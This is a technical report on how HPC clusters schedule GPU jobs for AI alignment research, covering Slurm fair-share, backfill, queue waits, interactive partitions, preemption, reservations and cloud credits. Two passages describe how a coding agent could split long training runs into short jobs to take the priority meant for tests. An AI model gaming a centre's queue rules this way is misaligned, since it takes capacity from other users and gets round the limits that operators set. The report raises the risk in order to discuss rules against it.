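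Slurm's default since version 19.05 is a different method, which SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm* explains. Centres arrange their users in a tree, for example with research groups as branches and people as leaves. At each level, Slurm calculates

L = S / U

for every branch, with S and U now measured against the other branches at that level. It sorts the branches by L and works down the tree to produce a single ranking of all users. A user's fair-share factor is their place in the ranking, counted from the bottom, divided by the number of users. On a machine with 200 users and no ties, the top user gets 1, the next gets 0.995 and the last gets 0.005.

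If all groups are at the same level, the one in the example has an L of 2/6, or 0.33, after its sweep. Its rank then depends on how much the other groups have used. If every other group has stayed within its share, the group ranks last, as it would have after using only twice its share. If most groups have overused by more, it could rank near the top.

Everyone in a higher-ranked group comes ahead of everyone in a lower-ranked one, so a new student who has never run a job can rank below most of the machine's users because a colleague in the same group ran a sweep last week.

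### Reservations and backfill

If Slurm started jobs strictly in order of priority, many nodes would stand idle while a large job waited for enough of them. Backfill starts smaller jobs on those idle nodes. According to SchedMD's *Scheduling Configuration Guide*, a lower-priority job may start early if it does not delay the expected start of any higher-priority job.

Imagine a machine with ten nodes. A running job occupies six of them and has four hours of its walltime left. The job at the top of the queue needs eight, so it cannot start on the four idle nodes. Slurm reserves eight nodes for it, starting in four hours. Until then:

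- A four-node job can start now if it requests four hours or less.
- A two-node job can start now even if it requests a whole day, because the top job will leave two nodes free.
- A three-node job that requests five hours has to wait, even if it would really finish in three.

A researcher who pads the walltime of a short experiment can therefore miss a gap that the experiment would have fitted. Padding also delays other people's jobs. If the six-node job has four hours of requested walltime left but finishes after one, the top job may still have to wait another three hours because a four-node backfilled job is using half of the nodes it needs. This can happen because backfill protects the start time Slurm expects, which is based on the walltimes users request.

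For the same reason, nobody can reliably predict when a job will start. Slurm gives an estimate, but it changes whenever a job finishes early or a higher-priority one arrives. Reuther and colleagues report that researchers who tried to predict waits with machine learning ran into the same problem with padded walltimes.

Predicting running times may work better, because users tend to submit similar jobs repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues grouped each user's jobs by size and running time, and found that nearly 90% fell into the user's ten most common groups. Jobs on the two company clusters for deep learning were less repetitive, with the three most common groups covering barely 60% of jobs, compared with over 80% on the scientific machines. This probably makes exploratory AI work harder to plan around.

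Some of Slurm's default settings also limit backfill. The scheduler considers only the 100 highest-priority jobs in each backfill pass, so a ten-minute job in 300th place may wait even when idle nodes could run it. It reserves whole nodes, even for a job that needs one GPU. It looks only one day ahead, and SchedMD advises centres to extend this to at least the longest walltime they allow. Otherwise a large job may get no reservation, and smaller jobs can keep taking the nodes it needs. Large centres probably change all these settings.

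### Walltime limits

Centres set a maximum walltime for each partition. The limit for GPU jobs is 48 hours on Delta and on DeltaAI, a newer machine at the same centre (ACCESS's *DeltaAI*), and also on the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's Bridges-2 (PSC's *Bridges-2 FAQ*). NSCC Singapore limits most GPU jobs to 24 hours. Its AI service accepts jobs of up to 120 hours on as many as four GPUs, but each user can run only one such job at a time.

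Most alignment experiments finish well within these limits. The reinforcement-learning run in *AVCORP* takes up to 34 hours, so it would fit within a 48-hour limit but not a 24-hour one. A full training run in *Alignment Pretraining* uses roughly 20,000 GPU-hours, which would take 125 hours on 160 GPUs. Under a 48-hour limit, the group would have to split it into at least three jobs. If the program had not saved its progress by the time the first job stopped, the group would lose 7,680 GPU-hours of work.

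The limits exist because a month-long job keeps other users off its nodes the whole time. With a 48-hour limit, every node comes free within two days, so the centre can promise a start time for a large job and empty the machine for repairs.

### Why a full machine has a long queue

A simple model shows how quickly waits grow as a machine fills up. Suppose the machine has c equal slots and each job takes one. Jobs arrive at random and start in the order they arrived. Job lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of s hours, so most jobs are fairly short and a few are very long. If the utilisation is ρ, an average of a = cρ slots are busy.

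The Erlang C formula gives the probability C that a new job finds every slot busy:

C = B / (B + Σ aᵏ/k!), where B = aᶜ / (c! × (1 − ρ))

The sum runs from k = 0 to k = c − 1. The mean wait, counting jobs that start at once, is then

W = C × s / (c × (1 − ρ))

For ten slots and jobs that average 12 hours, the results are:

| Utilisation | Chance that all slots are busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
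| 70% | 22% | 0.9 hours |
| 80% | 41% | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 67% | 8 hours |
| 95% | 83% | 20 hours |
| 99% | 96% | 116 hours |

The wait grows so fast because the queue needs spare capacity to clear a backlog. On average, two of the ten slots are free at 80% utilisation, but only half a slot is free at 95%. A busy morning at 95% utilisation can therefore leave a queue that lasts for days.

Raising utilisation from 80% to 95% gives the centre 19% more computing from the same hardware but makes each job wait about 17 hours longer. This is probably worthwhile for a group that can submit 20 independent runs together, but if each run depends on the one before it, the group waits about two weeks longer in total.

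The mean wait is also proportional to the mean job length. If jobs averaged one hour instead of 12, the wait at 95% would be about 1.7 hours.

Waits on real machines can be shorter or longer than in this model. Most machines have far more than ten slots, which makes waits much shorter. With 100 slots at 95% utilisation, the same formula gives a mean wait of about 1.2 hours, because some job is nearly always about to finish. A centre can lose this advantage by dividing its machine into many separate parts. Microsoft's Philly cluster had 14 virtual clusters, and Zhang and colleagues often found jobs waiting in one while GPUs in another were idle.

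Waits are also longer than the model predicts because job lengths usually vary more than in the exponential distribution it assumes. A standard approximation multiplies the predicted wait by (1 + v²)/2, where v is the standard deviation of job lengths divided by their mean. The model assumes v = 1, and with v = 3 the wait would be five times as long. Jobs that need many nodes at once lengthen waits too, because some nodes sit idle while the scheduler gathers the rest.

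Jobs also arrive at an uneven rate. On SenseTime's Helios cluster, Zhang and colleagues found about 11 times as many submissions in the busiest hour of the day as in the quietest, though the scientific machines Mira and Theta had no such working-day peak. Formulas for a steady queue don't cover the rush before many awards expire together, because the queue keeps growing until the rush ends.

Utilisation also counts a reserved GPU as busy even if it does no work. In August 2025, UVA Research Computing, which runs the University of Virginia's clusters, announced alerts for users whose jobs left their GPUs idle. It had found many such jobs during "significant queuing delays". Some users queuing for a full machine may therefore be waiting for GPUs that are reserved but idle.

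### Measured waits

ACCESS publishes recent wait times for two national machines. The next table gives 30-day averages for their main GPU partitions. The May figures come from ACCESS's *NCSA Delta GPU (Delta GPU)*.

| Machine and GPUs per node | Wait, 30 days to 2 May 2026 | Wait, 30 days to 26 October 2026 | Running time, same October period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, 4 A100s | 9.1 hours | 5.1 hours | 1.5 hours |
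| Delta, 8 A100s | 7.2 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Delta, 4 A40s | 6.0 hours | 4.2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Delta, 8 H200s | 12.3 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| DeltaAI, 4 GH200s | Not available | 2.6 hours | 1.1 hours |

In October, jobs in Delta's largest A100 partition waited more than three times as long as they ran. At that rate, a researcher whose next run depends on the previous result could complete one or two rounds in a working day. In May, the researcher would usually have completed one.

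Waits also varied widely around these averages. ACCESS gives a range of 0 to 29.9 hours for the October wait on the largest A100 partition. These are probably daily averages rather than waits for single jobs, because the matching range for running time stops at 2.9 hours, and it is very unlikely that none of the 79,251 jobs, which had a 48-hour limit, ran longer than that. A group could have found the queue almost empty on one day and waited more than a day on another.

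ACCESS does not break these waits down by job size or length, so a researcher can't use them to estimate the wait for a half-hour job on one GPU. NERSC's *Heatmap of Queue Wait Times and Number of Jobs* is more useful for planning a particular experiment because it shows average waits on Perlmutter for the dates and service classes a user chooses.

Zhang and colleagues compare waits by job size and length, but their records date from 2017 to 2023. Jobs longer than a day waited longest on all five machines, which the researchers attribute mostly to backfill. By size, medium jobs waited longest on every machine except Theta. Medium meant 10% to 30% of the machine on Mira and Blue Waters, and up to eight GPUs on the company clusters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the largest jobs waited less because centres gave them special treatment.

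### Which experiments the queue suits

A short job on one GPU is the easiest kind to place. Training a sparse autoencoder for 13 minutes, or fine-tuning a model for half an hour, fits into gaps in the schedule that almost no other job can use. Sharing nodes also seems to shorten the wait. Reuther and colleagues looked at a year of jobs at GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, and found that jobs on shared nodes started sooner than those that took whole nodes.

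Sweeps do well for the same reason. A sweep of 60 one-GPU runs does not need 60 GPUs at once, so Slurm can start four runs in one gap and ten in another.

A long run can also wait less if it can stop and restart. Delta has partitions for jobs that can tolerate interruption, and in October A100 jobs there waited 0.4 hours on average, compared with 5.1 hours in the main partition. But interruptible A40 jobs waited 6.9 hours, longer than jobs in the ordinary A40 partition. Only a few hundred jobs used either interruptible partition, so these averages are a poor guide to next month's waits.

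A chain of dependent runs takes a long time even if Slurm places each job well. At the average wait of 5.1 hours, twenty half-hour patching experiments run one after another would spend 102 hours in the queue. Zheng and colleagues similarly point out that delays to trial jobs, which users run to check a script before the main experiment, delay the whole project.

A medium-sized training run on 80 GPUs would take a fifth of the nodes in Delta's largest A100 partition. It is too big for most gaps in the schedule, so it usually needs a reservation, but it gets fewer priority points for size than a job on half the machine. At a centre with a special class for large jobs, a job just below the size threshold is worst off, because it is nearly as hard to place as the jobs above the threshold but gets none of their priority.

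The same kind of threshold can affect how much of an award a job uses. With NERSC's discount for large GPU jobs, a one-hour job on 120 nodes uses 120 node-hours, while one on 128 nodes uses only 64. A group slightly below a threshold should check whether its training run can use a few more nodes. If it can't, the group may do better with a longer run on far fewer nodes, as long as the program can save its progress.

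### Job arrays

A job array runs one script many times with a different number each time. The script uses the number to look up its settings, for example layer 12, strength 3 and seed 2. The researcher submits the array once, and Slurm schedules each run as a separate job. If one fails, the researcher can rerun it without repeating the others.

Very short tasks waste time because each one has to load the model. The steering experiment described earlier has 2,000 tests of four and a half minutes each. If loading the model takes three minutes, running every test as its own task adds 100 GPU-hours. Putting 20 tests in each task reduces that to five GPU-hours, and each task still takes only about 93 minutes. It also reduces the number of tasks from 2,000 to 100, which helps at centres that cap the number of jobs, such as NSCC Singapore, where the usual limit is 100 per user.

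Under fair-share, the first tasks in an array count as recent use and can lower the priority of the rest. A researcher should therefore put the most informative settings first. If those results answer the question, the researcher can cancel the remaining tasks and keep the hours for something else.

### Checkpointing

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything a program needs to continue after it stops. For a training run, that means the model's parameters, the internal state of the training algorithm, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. The program writes a checkpoint at regular intervals, and each time it starts, it looks for the latest one and carries on from there.

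A training checkpoint usually stores each parameter along with two running averages, so a model with 6.9 billion parameters needs about 83 GB per checkpoint at four bytes per number. If saving takes two minutes, an hourly checkpoint adds about 3% to the running time, and an unexpected stop loses half an hour of work on average. Low-rank adaptation needs much smaller checkpoints because it leaves the original model unchanged.

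Saving a checkpoint does not put the job back in the queue. On DeltaAI, an interrupted job restarts automatically only if the user requested this in the script. A run that reaches its walltime limit needs a new job to continue. The researcher can submit that job in advance and have Slurm hold it until the first one ends.

Checkpointing also lets a group split a long run into short jobs that suit backfill. This helps only if the short waits add up to less than the long one. Suppose a 40-hour job would wait 20 hours, and the group could split it into ten four-hour jobs. The result would arrive ten hours sooner if each short job waited one hour, but ten hours later if each waited three. A group can easily test this by submitting the first piece and seeing how long it waits.

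Splitting work into short jobs can help one group but could slow the machine down if everybody did it. Zheng and colleagues warn that a coding agent could cut its work into five-minute jobs with checkpoints to gain the priority meant for genuine trials, and that so many tiny jobs would add to the scheduler's load. A centre that wants to favour short experiments would therefore need to limit how many each user can run. NSCC Singapore, for example, sets a simple two-job limit on its short GPU queue.

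## Ways to start work without waiting in the queue

A job can start at once only if a suitable GPU is free. Centres can keep some nodes free for short jobs, stop other people's jobs, let several users share a node, or book nodes in advance. Public programmes can also give a team its own nodes, or money to rent nodes from a cloud company. Each of these options leaves hardware idle, raises the charge or delays someone else's work.

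### Debug and interactive partitions

The simplest arrangement is a debug queue, where users check that a program works before they submit the real run. Reuther and colleagues say the usual time limit is 30 minutes to two hours, and consider these queues too small and too short for most interactive work. Many centres therefore offer a separate service for people who want to work directly on a compute node. The table combines NERSC's limits for Perlmutter with those in BriCS's *Job scheduling* and NCAR's *Job-submission queues and charges*.

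| Service | Largest job | Longest session | Jobs per user | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC debug | 32 GPUs | 30 minutes | 2 running | Normal |
| NERSC interactive | 16 GPUs | 4 hours | 2 running | Normal |
| NERSC shared interactive | 2 GPUs | 4 hours | 2 running | Normal |
| NERSC notebooks | 16 GPUs | 6 hours | 1 running | Normal |
| Isambard-AI interactive | 16 GPUs | 8 hours | 1 running, 1 waiting | 1.5 times normal |
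| NCAR Derecho develop | 8 GPUs | 6 hours | More than one | Normal |

Isambard-AI reserves a small pool of nodes for interactive jobs. At NERSC, all jobs join the same queue, and a job's class determines its starting position. Interactive jobs and notebooks get high priority. Debug jobs get the same priority as ordinary jobs and probably start early mainly because they are short.

NERSC also cancels an interactive request if no node comes free within six minutes, unless the user has asked to wait longer. The researcher then knows the machine is full and can do something else, and the session can't start unannounced at 3 a.m. and waste the hours it uses.

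The project described earlier, with 20 dependent rounds of half an hour of running and half an hour of reading, needs 20 hours of session time, which is five sessions at NERSC or three on Isambard-AI. Because the GPU sits idle for half of that time and Isambard-AI adds a surcharge, the project uses 30 GPU-hours there instead of the ten it would use as batch jobs. The extra 20 GPU-hours are well worth it, because at Delta's average October wait the batch jobs would have spent 102 hours in the queue.

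The surcharge matters more for bigger jobs. With the surcharge, someone who held all 16 GPUs for eight hours a day would use up 192 GPU-hours of their allocation daily and exhaust a Gateway award of 10,000 in 52 days.

### How many nodes to set aside

Over a decade of workshops and meetings, practitioners have fairly consistently told Reuther and colleagues that a centre can serve most interactive users by setting aside less than 10% of its nodes. The figure doesn't come from a measurement, and the practitioners disagree about whether 10% is enough and what a centre should do when it isn't.

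The queueing formula from the previous section suggests that even a small pool can keep waits short. Suppose a centre sets aside 40 GPUs, less than 1% of Isambard-AI, for sessions that take one GPU and last an hour on average. If the pool is 80% busy, it handles about 256 sessions in an eight-hour day, and the mean wait is about one minute. If it is 95% busy, the mean wait rises to 20 minutes.

Longer sessions raise the wait in proportion, so eight-hour sessions at 80% would mean a wait of about seven minutes, and the pool would serve only 32 of them a day. Larger sessions do more damage. If everyone took 16 GPUs, the pool would have room for two people. Limits on the length and size of each session may therefore matter more than the exact percentage of nodes a centre sets aside. (The formula also assumes that people arrive at random, which is too kind to Monday mornings.)

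Most of the waste would happen at night. A pool that is 80% busy for eight hours and empty for the other 16 has a utilisation of 27%. If a centre set aside 10% of its machine for a pool used this way, it would lose about 7% of its total capacity. If it set aside 1%, it would lose about 0.7%.

GWDG, the Göttingen centre, has published some of the few records comparing interactive and ordinary jobs. Its clusters ran about 3.5 million jobs in a year, and the interactive ones started significantly faster. But only about 16,000 jobs, or 0.5%, were interactive, including those from Jupyter, the most common notebook software. About 220,000 of the 3.5 million jobs ran on shared nodes.

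These data are not enough to determine how large a pool should be. The 0.5% is a share of jobs, not GPU-hours, and it reflects what GWDG offered as well as what its users wanted. Reuther and colleagues plot the waits without giving averages, and they left out a few jobs that waited more than 500 hours. Interactive jobs also tend to be small and short, so many would have started sooner than average in any queue. GWDG's interactive nodes also let users share hardware, so it is hard to say how much of the faster start comes from the partition itself.

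Setting nodes aside for interactive work is also much easier on a machine with spare capacity, because when the queue is long, other users are waiting for every idle node in the interactive pool. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the British government's first evaluation of AIRR found that its capacity met demand during the period studied. The evaluators added that capacity was already starting to limit demand as further allocations rolled out, particularly those for start-ups.

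### Long runs disguised as short ones

A coding agent can exploit any class that gives short jobs a faster start by cutting a long run into short pieces, a trick that Zheng and colleagues warn about. The agent can resubmit the pieces all night and get a two-day training run through a queue meant for tests.

The reinforcement-learning run in *AVCORP* takes up to 34 hours on one GPU. If it were split into half-hour jobs for the test queue, and each job lost three minutes to loading and saving, a 34-hour run would need 76 jobs and use only about four extra GPU-hours. The harm would be to people with real tests to run, because the training jobs would fill the test queue.

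Centres use several rules against this:

- **Limits on purpose.** NERSC's *Resource Usage Policies* bans finished research runs from the debug class, and bans "chaining", in which one batch script submits another. NERSC can suspend the accounts of people who use debug for such runs.
- **Limits on how jobs start.** NERSC accepts interactive jobs only through a command that opens a live session, so users can't submit a stack of scripts.
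- **Limits on numbers.** Isambard-AI's limit of one running and one waiting interactive job means that nobody can hold more than 16 GPUs in the pool at once.
- **Higher prices.** Isambard-AI's surcharge makes the fast route worse value for anyone who doesn't need it.

The surcharge is probably the weakest of these. The *AVCORP* run would fit into five eight-hour sessions on Isambard-AI, and the surcharge would add 17 GPU-hours, which a group with thousands of unused hours would hardly notice. BriCS also forbids large volumes of batch work in the interactive pool and monitors how people use it.

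Limits on the number of sessions per person are more reliable, but they let a laboratory with ten students hold ten sessions while a researcher working alone gets one. A centre could instead cap each project's weekly GPU-hours in the fast class. Users would then gain nothing by splitting up a long run, because 76 pieces would use slightly more of the cap than the single run.

Rules about what a fast queue may be used for are hard to apply to automated research. An agent might submit a test, read the result, change the experiment and submit another. A fast queue is meant to help with dependent runs like these, but in the job records they would look much like chaining. NERSC's definition of chaining covers a batch script that submits another script, so an agent working from a login node may fall outside it, but staff could reasonably want to ask what the agent was doing.

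Chaining jobs is acceptable in the ordinary queue. Isambard-AI stops ordinary jobs after 24 hours, and BriCS advises users with longer runs to submit a sequence of dependent jobs. BriCS limits each user to 256 running jobs and 512 in total, and immediately rejects any submission above that. A sweep of 60 fine-tuning runs fits well within these limits, but an agent that tried to submit thousands of tiny jobs would get errors.

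### Interrupting jobs that can wait

Preemption means stopping or suspending a running job so that a more urgent one can start. It keeps nodes set aside for urgent jobs from sitting idle at night, because other jobs can use them until somebody needs them.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has gone furthest with this by putting interactive jobs ahead of batch jobs on most of its machines. *Optimizing Diverse Workloads and System Resource Usage with Slurm* (Byun, Arcand and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides by the laboratory's staff, describes the method. According to the slides, a batch machine keeps 90% of its nodes in use, but users wait an hour for each hour they run. An interactive machine starts jobs immediately but keeps 50% of its nodes in use, so each hour of work ties up 1.8 times as much hardware as on a batch machine.

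The laboratory fills the other nodes with "spot jobs", which have to stop quickly when an interactive job arrives. A job with 4,096 processes used to take 80 seconds to clear, because the scheduler handled every process separately. The laboratory's software now gives the scheduler one task per node and uses a small program on each node to manage the rest, which cuts the time to 0.8 seconds.

Byun and colleagues say that interactive supercomputing allows "ten development turns/day instead of one turn/week". They built the system, so their assessment is not independent, and the 90% and 50% look like round illustrative figures. The review's account of the laboratory's policy is not independent either, because Reuther also works there and helped write the slides. But in the SuperCloud records described earlier, about 70% of GPU jobs started within a minute, which suggests that the approach works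 at MIT. It may work less well at a national centre that cannot buy enough GPUs to meet demand.

Even this laboratory now caps the number of interactive jobs each person can have, because some users opened large numbers of them and left them doing little. The example limit in the slides is two.

An interrupted job needs time to save its work. At the University of Chicago, where interactive jobs can also interrupt ordinary ones, a job gets a warning and five minutes to write a checkpoint before the scheduler stops it and puts it back in the queue. According to the university's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy*, the job later restarts from the beginning of its script, so a program that does not load its checkpoint repeats all its work.

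Centres encourage people to accept interruption by charging less:

| Job on one node | Normal charge | NERSC preemptible | NCAR preemptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.5 node-hours | 2 node-hours | 0.1 node-hours |
| 10 hours | 10 node-hours | 4 node-hours | 2 node-hours |
| 40 hours | 40 node-hours | 11.5 node-hours | Over the 24-hour limit |

NERSC's discount applies only after a job's first two hours, and the minimum charge is two hours, so a half-hour experiment is charged four times as much as it would be as an ordinary job. For short tests, NERSC has a separate class that charges a quarter of the normal rate but may stop a job after five minutes. NCAR charges a fifth of the normal rate from the start, but runs discounted jobs only on nodes that would otherwise be idle.

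These discounts work well for evaluations and sweeps, where losing one run out of 60 does little harm, and for training runs that save checkpoints. They don't suit a patching session, because an interrupted researcher would lose the loaded model and might lose their train of thought.

The discount may also attract too few users, or the wrong ones. GWDG has begun to offer preemptible jobs, but its users have made little use of them, and the centre is looking for incentives. Saving GPU-hours matters a lot to a group that is about to run out, but hardly at all to an interpretability group that will use 4% of its award. The interpretability group might let the centre interrupt its overnight evaluations in return for a faster start the next morning. Some centres offer higher priority instead of a discount, according to Reuther and colleagues. Higher priority is more useful to small exploratory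 projects.

### Sharing nodes and GPUs

Sharing lets more people use the same hardware at once. It suits interactive work because the GPU is idle while the researcher reads. GWDG's interactive partitions are oversubscribed, meaning the centre accepts more work on a node than the node can run at full speed. This is sensible as long as the users don't all run their work at the same time.

When users share a node, each usually gets one or more whole GPUs. A one-GPU job on Isambard-AI also gets 72 CPU cores and 115 GB of CPU memory. This gives it a fixed quarter of the node, so it cannot easily slow down other jobs there.

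A single GPU can also be divided into slices, and NHR@ZIB charges about a seventh as much for a slice as for a whole GPU. Memory limits which models a slice can hold. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, which leaves little room for saved activations in a 20 GB slice. A model with 1 or 2 billion parameters fits comfortably. The 70-billion-parameter model in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* needed two whole H100s, so it is too large for a slice.

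Sharing a node can also cause failures that are hard to trace. Byun and colleagues describe jobs that used more memory than their owners expected, crashing the node and everyone else's work on it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory responded by letting each node serve only one user at a time. That user can still run several jobs there, but their mistakes no longer crash other users' jobs. The policy does leave more hardware idle. In an example from the slides, one user's job left two GPUs on a node unused.

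### Booking ahead

With an advance reservation, a centre promises certain nodes to a group at a set time. The scheduler does not start a job on those nodes if it would still be running when the reservation begins. The main weakness is that the group has to know in advance when it will need the nodes.

NERSC charges for the whole reservation, including gaps between jobs and time spent rebooting the nodes, and gives no discounts. A group that books four nodes for eight hours is charged 32 node-hours even if its jobs use only ten. This is fair, since nobody else could use the nodes, and it discourages people from booking a whole day when they might need only an hour.

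Reservations suit scheduled events such as workshops. The University of Exeter's *First Batch Job with Slurm*, a set of exercises for a workshop on Isambard 3, relies on a reservation that limits each participant to two nodes. With the reservation, thirty students can submit their first jobs and see results within the same 15 minutes. A safety team could reserve nodes for a day of adversarial testing with outside experts, so that the experts don't spend the day waiting for a model to load.

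Some centres also use reservations to make up for a lack of interactive nodes. *Interactive jobs*, from Sulis, a British service that mainly runs batch work, warns that a busy machine may have no node free at a convenient time and suggests that users ask about booking one. Reuther and colleagues point out that reservations do not help with unpredictable work. A researcher who gets an unexpected result at 11 a.m. may want to run another experiment at 11.30, and a booking for a later day would be too late.

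A regular booking might work better. If a group reserved one four-GPU node every Tuesday and Thursday afternoon for four hours, it would use 32 GPU-hours a week, or about 420 in three months. Even a small award could cover this. The group could run about eight half-hour experiments a week, with half an hour to think about each, and more if two members worked on different GPUs. But the centre's staff would have to manage the bookings, and they might object if every small group wanted the same afternoons.

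NERSC also has a very high-priority class called "realtime", which users have to request specially. It is for work connected to something outside the machine that needs processing on demand, so a researcher who only wants results sooner presumably doesn't qualify.

### Nodes for one team

A team that has its own nodes for several weeks only has to wait for its own members' jobs. The NAIRR pilot offered projects dedicated nodes through Nvidia's DGX Cloud, but that contribution was on pause by September 2025, so new applicants can't count on it.

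The team, rather than the centre, then has to keep the hardware busy. A node with eight GPUs provides 5,376 GPU-hours in four weeks. Someone who works on it for 40 hours a week is present for 24% of that time, and uses 3% of the capacity if they run one single-GPU experiment at a time. To use more of it, the team can explore by day and run sweeps and evaluations overnight. This fits alignment research well, as long as the team has prepared the overnight work before its weeks on the node begin. A team that starts by installing software may waste its first week.

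The arrangements differ greatly in how much capacity they use for the same work. The next table compares them for one researcher who works with one GPU for eight hours. It counts each hour on a GPU slice as a fraction of a GPU-hour, based on the rate charged for the slice.

| Arrangement | GPU-hours used |
|---|---|
| Slice of a GPU at NHR@ZIB | 1.1 |
| NERSC shared interactive, two sessions | 8 |
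| Isambard-AI interactive | 12 |
| Reserved four-GPU node at NERSC | 32 |
| Eight-GPU node held for 24 hours | 192 |

The last figure is high, but it falls quickly if the other GPUs have work to do. If the team kept all eight GPUs busy for 16 hours overnight, the node would do 136 GPU-hours of work a day, or 71% of its capacity.

Dedicated time on a public machine may also be interrupted. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* offers dedicated AIRR computing to research fellows. If other priorities disrupt their work, it promises advance notice and help with rescheduling. Fellows must first request a Gateway award to learn the system and fix technical problems before the research begins.

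### Cloud credits

A cloud company can usually start a machine within minutes because it keeps spare ones, and its prices cover their idle time. A public programme that gives out cloud credits is therefore also paying for the company's idle machines.

Published prices give a rough idea of the cost. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* estimates that the 810,100 GPU-hours its cluster delivered in the year to date would have cost $2.7 million at public on-demand rates, or about $3.33 each. The university calls this an estimate mainly because its records do not show which GPU model each job used. Igoe's *Ownership vs Rental*, a cost model for an Irish national cluster, assumes €2.50 per GPU-hour for GPUs rented for a whole year. The average INCITE award implied very roughly one or two dollars per GPU-hour.

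The cheaper yearly rate is a bad deal for interactive work, because the renter pays day and night. The cost of each hour used is

p / u

where p is the hourly price and u is the fraction of time in use. Someone who uses a GPU for 40 hours a week has u = 0.24, so €2.50 becomes about €10.50. Renting on demand and switching the GPU off in the evening would cost about a third as much. Igoe's model assumes that an owned cluster would be in use 65% of the time. A well-filled national machine does better than that, which is the best argument for sending sweeps there and renting only for exploration.

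Renting GPUs costs little for very small projects. A patching project that needs 70 GPU-hours would cost $233 at $3.33 an hour, with no queue and no proposal. If the researcher would otherwise have to wait a month for a Gateway award, a university that refuses to pay loses more than it saves.

Public cloud schemes have concentrated on much larger amounts. AIRR's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small and medium-sized British firms up to £400,000 each. It was open for only a week, from 17 to 24 July 2026, and AIRR planned to set up the successful projects in August. At the two prices above, which come to a little over £2 per GPU-hour, £400,000 would buy roughly 160,000 to 185,000 GPU-hours, more than the largest award on AIRR's old Innovator route.

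The government aimed to choose about 20 projects, costing up to £8 million in total. Assessors scored each application on national benefit, impact, the difference AIRR support would make, and the team's ability to deliver. If too many firms applied, the assessors would filter them on national benefit and ability to deliver, then draw lots among those that passed. Firms could also get help from software engineers at the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory. The call has closed, but unsuccessful firms may get another chance if there are further rounds.

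No university group could apply, but the government has planned a broader scheme. *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025), a notice to potential suppliers from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), proposed a contract worth up to £250 million over up to four years, for academics and public bodies as well as smaller firms. The contract would provide a fixed amount of cloud capacity and extra GPUs on demand, and the supplier would probably subcontract to several cloud companies. At £2.50 per GPU-hour, the full sum would pay for about 3,000 GPUs running continuously for four years, more than half the number in Isambard-AI. The real figure would be lower, because the money also has to cover tax, storage and support.

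The estimated contract start date in the notice was May 2026. At the end of July, DSIT (2026) still described the cloud service as planned, and the government's *AI Research Resource* page lists only Isambard-AI and Zenith. If the service opens, its value for small experiments will depend on the access rules. On-demand GPUs start in minutes, but that saves little time if each researcher has to wait a month for permission to use them.

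### A cluster for safety researchers

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, runs a GPU cluster and gives AI safety researchers free access to it. Applicants do not have to present a study of deceptive models as materials science or industrial strategy, which removes one of the main difficulties they face with public programmes.

A specialised cluster is still shared, so it still has a queue. But if most users run patching experiments, probes and small fine-tuning jobs, a newcomer may wait much less than on an equally full machine that runs day-long simulations. A few users with long reinforcement-learning runs could make waits long again, so the cluster still needs limits on long jobs.

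Many researchers already use smaller, local machines. Salmon reports a survey for the British government in which almost half of respondents used local or private clusters, even though the survey probably over-represented users of national facilities. A group with two or three GPUs in its own department can run exploratory experiments there without asking anyone, then submit the large sweep to the national machine once it knows what to run. However, the group has to keep its software working on both machines.

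## Software environments and services that stay running

A researcher who gets a GPU within a minute may still spend the afternoon working out why a library won't install. Even when the software works, every new job has to reload the model before the experiment can begin. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on a server with four H100s, loading a model with 8 billion parameters took about six seconds and patching its activations on a batch of 32 examples took a third of a second.

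Six seconds is bearable, but they also found that loading time grows almost in proportion to a model's size, and the largest open models need several nodes. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 GB, so it needs three nodes with four 96 GB GPUs each. A researcher could keep it loaded in an interactive session, but at Isambard-AI's rates this would use 144 GPU-hours in an eight-hour day. If ten researchers did this, they would hold ten identical copies on 120 GPUs, most of them idle while people read their results.

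An inference service keeps one copy of a model loaded and uses it to answer requests from all users. Some supercomputing centres now run such services, although batch queues are designed for jobs that end.

### Containers, node checks and storage on Alps

CSCS, the Swiss centre, has described its attempts to adapt in unusual detail. Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX*, look back on the period since 2023, when Swiss AI researchers first got access to the centre's Alps machine and its 10,752 GPUs. They list seven difficulties:

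- New users don't know how queues and other parts of a supercomputer work, and their mistakes can slow down other people's jobs.
- A project's needs change as it moves from preparing data to training a model to running it, and a job scheduler suits only some of these stages.
- Teams waste time solving the same technical problems separately.
- Researchers want to move their work between machines without rebuilding it.
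- The usual storage handles some machine-learning data badly.
- Public centres have fewer staff and less money than the leading commercial ones.
- Machine learning brings new security risks.

CSCS relies on containers for its software environments. A container packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so it runs in much the same way on any machine. Most machine-learning researchers already use containers, and GPU manufacturers publish ready-made ones. On Alps, a user writes a short text file that names the container and the folders it can access, then adds one option to the job script. When the job starts, CSCS's software adds the libraries the container needs to use the machine's GPUs, network and storage at full speed.

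A container built for one type of processor may not run on another. Alps has ARM processors, which most servers do not, and Conciatore and colleagues had to abandon one of Nvidia's ready-made containers because it had no ARM version. A group that moves between an ordinary departmental server and Alps may have to build a separate container for each.

The file systems on Alps read large files quickly, but machine-learning programs often read many small files in random order, which causes delays. Schuppli and colleagues encourage users to pack the small files into one compressed file that a job can open like a folder. This also helps containers start faster.

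CSCS has also developed a quick check of a job's nodes just before the real work begins. It looks for problems such as an overheated GPU, memory that an earlier job has left full, or a slow network connection. The job can then stop early or leave out the bad node. If each node has a probability p of being faulty, the chance that a job on n nodes gets at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

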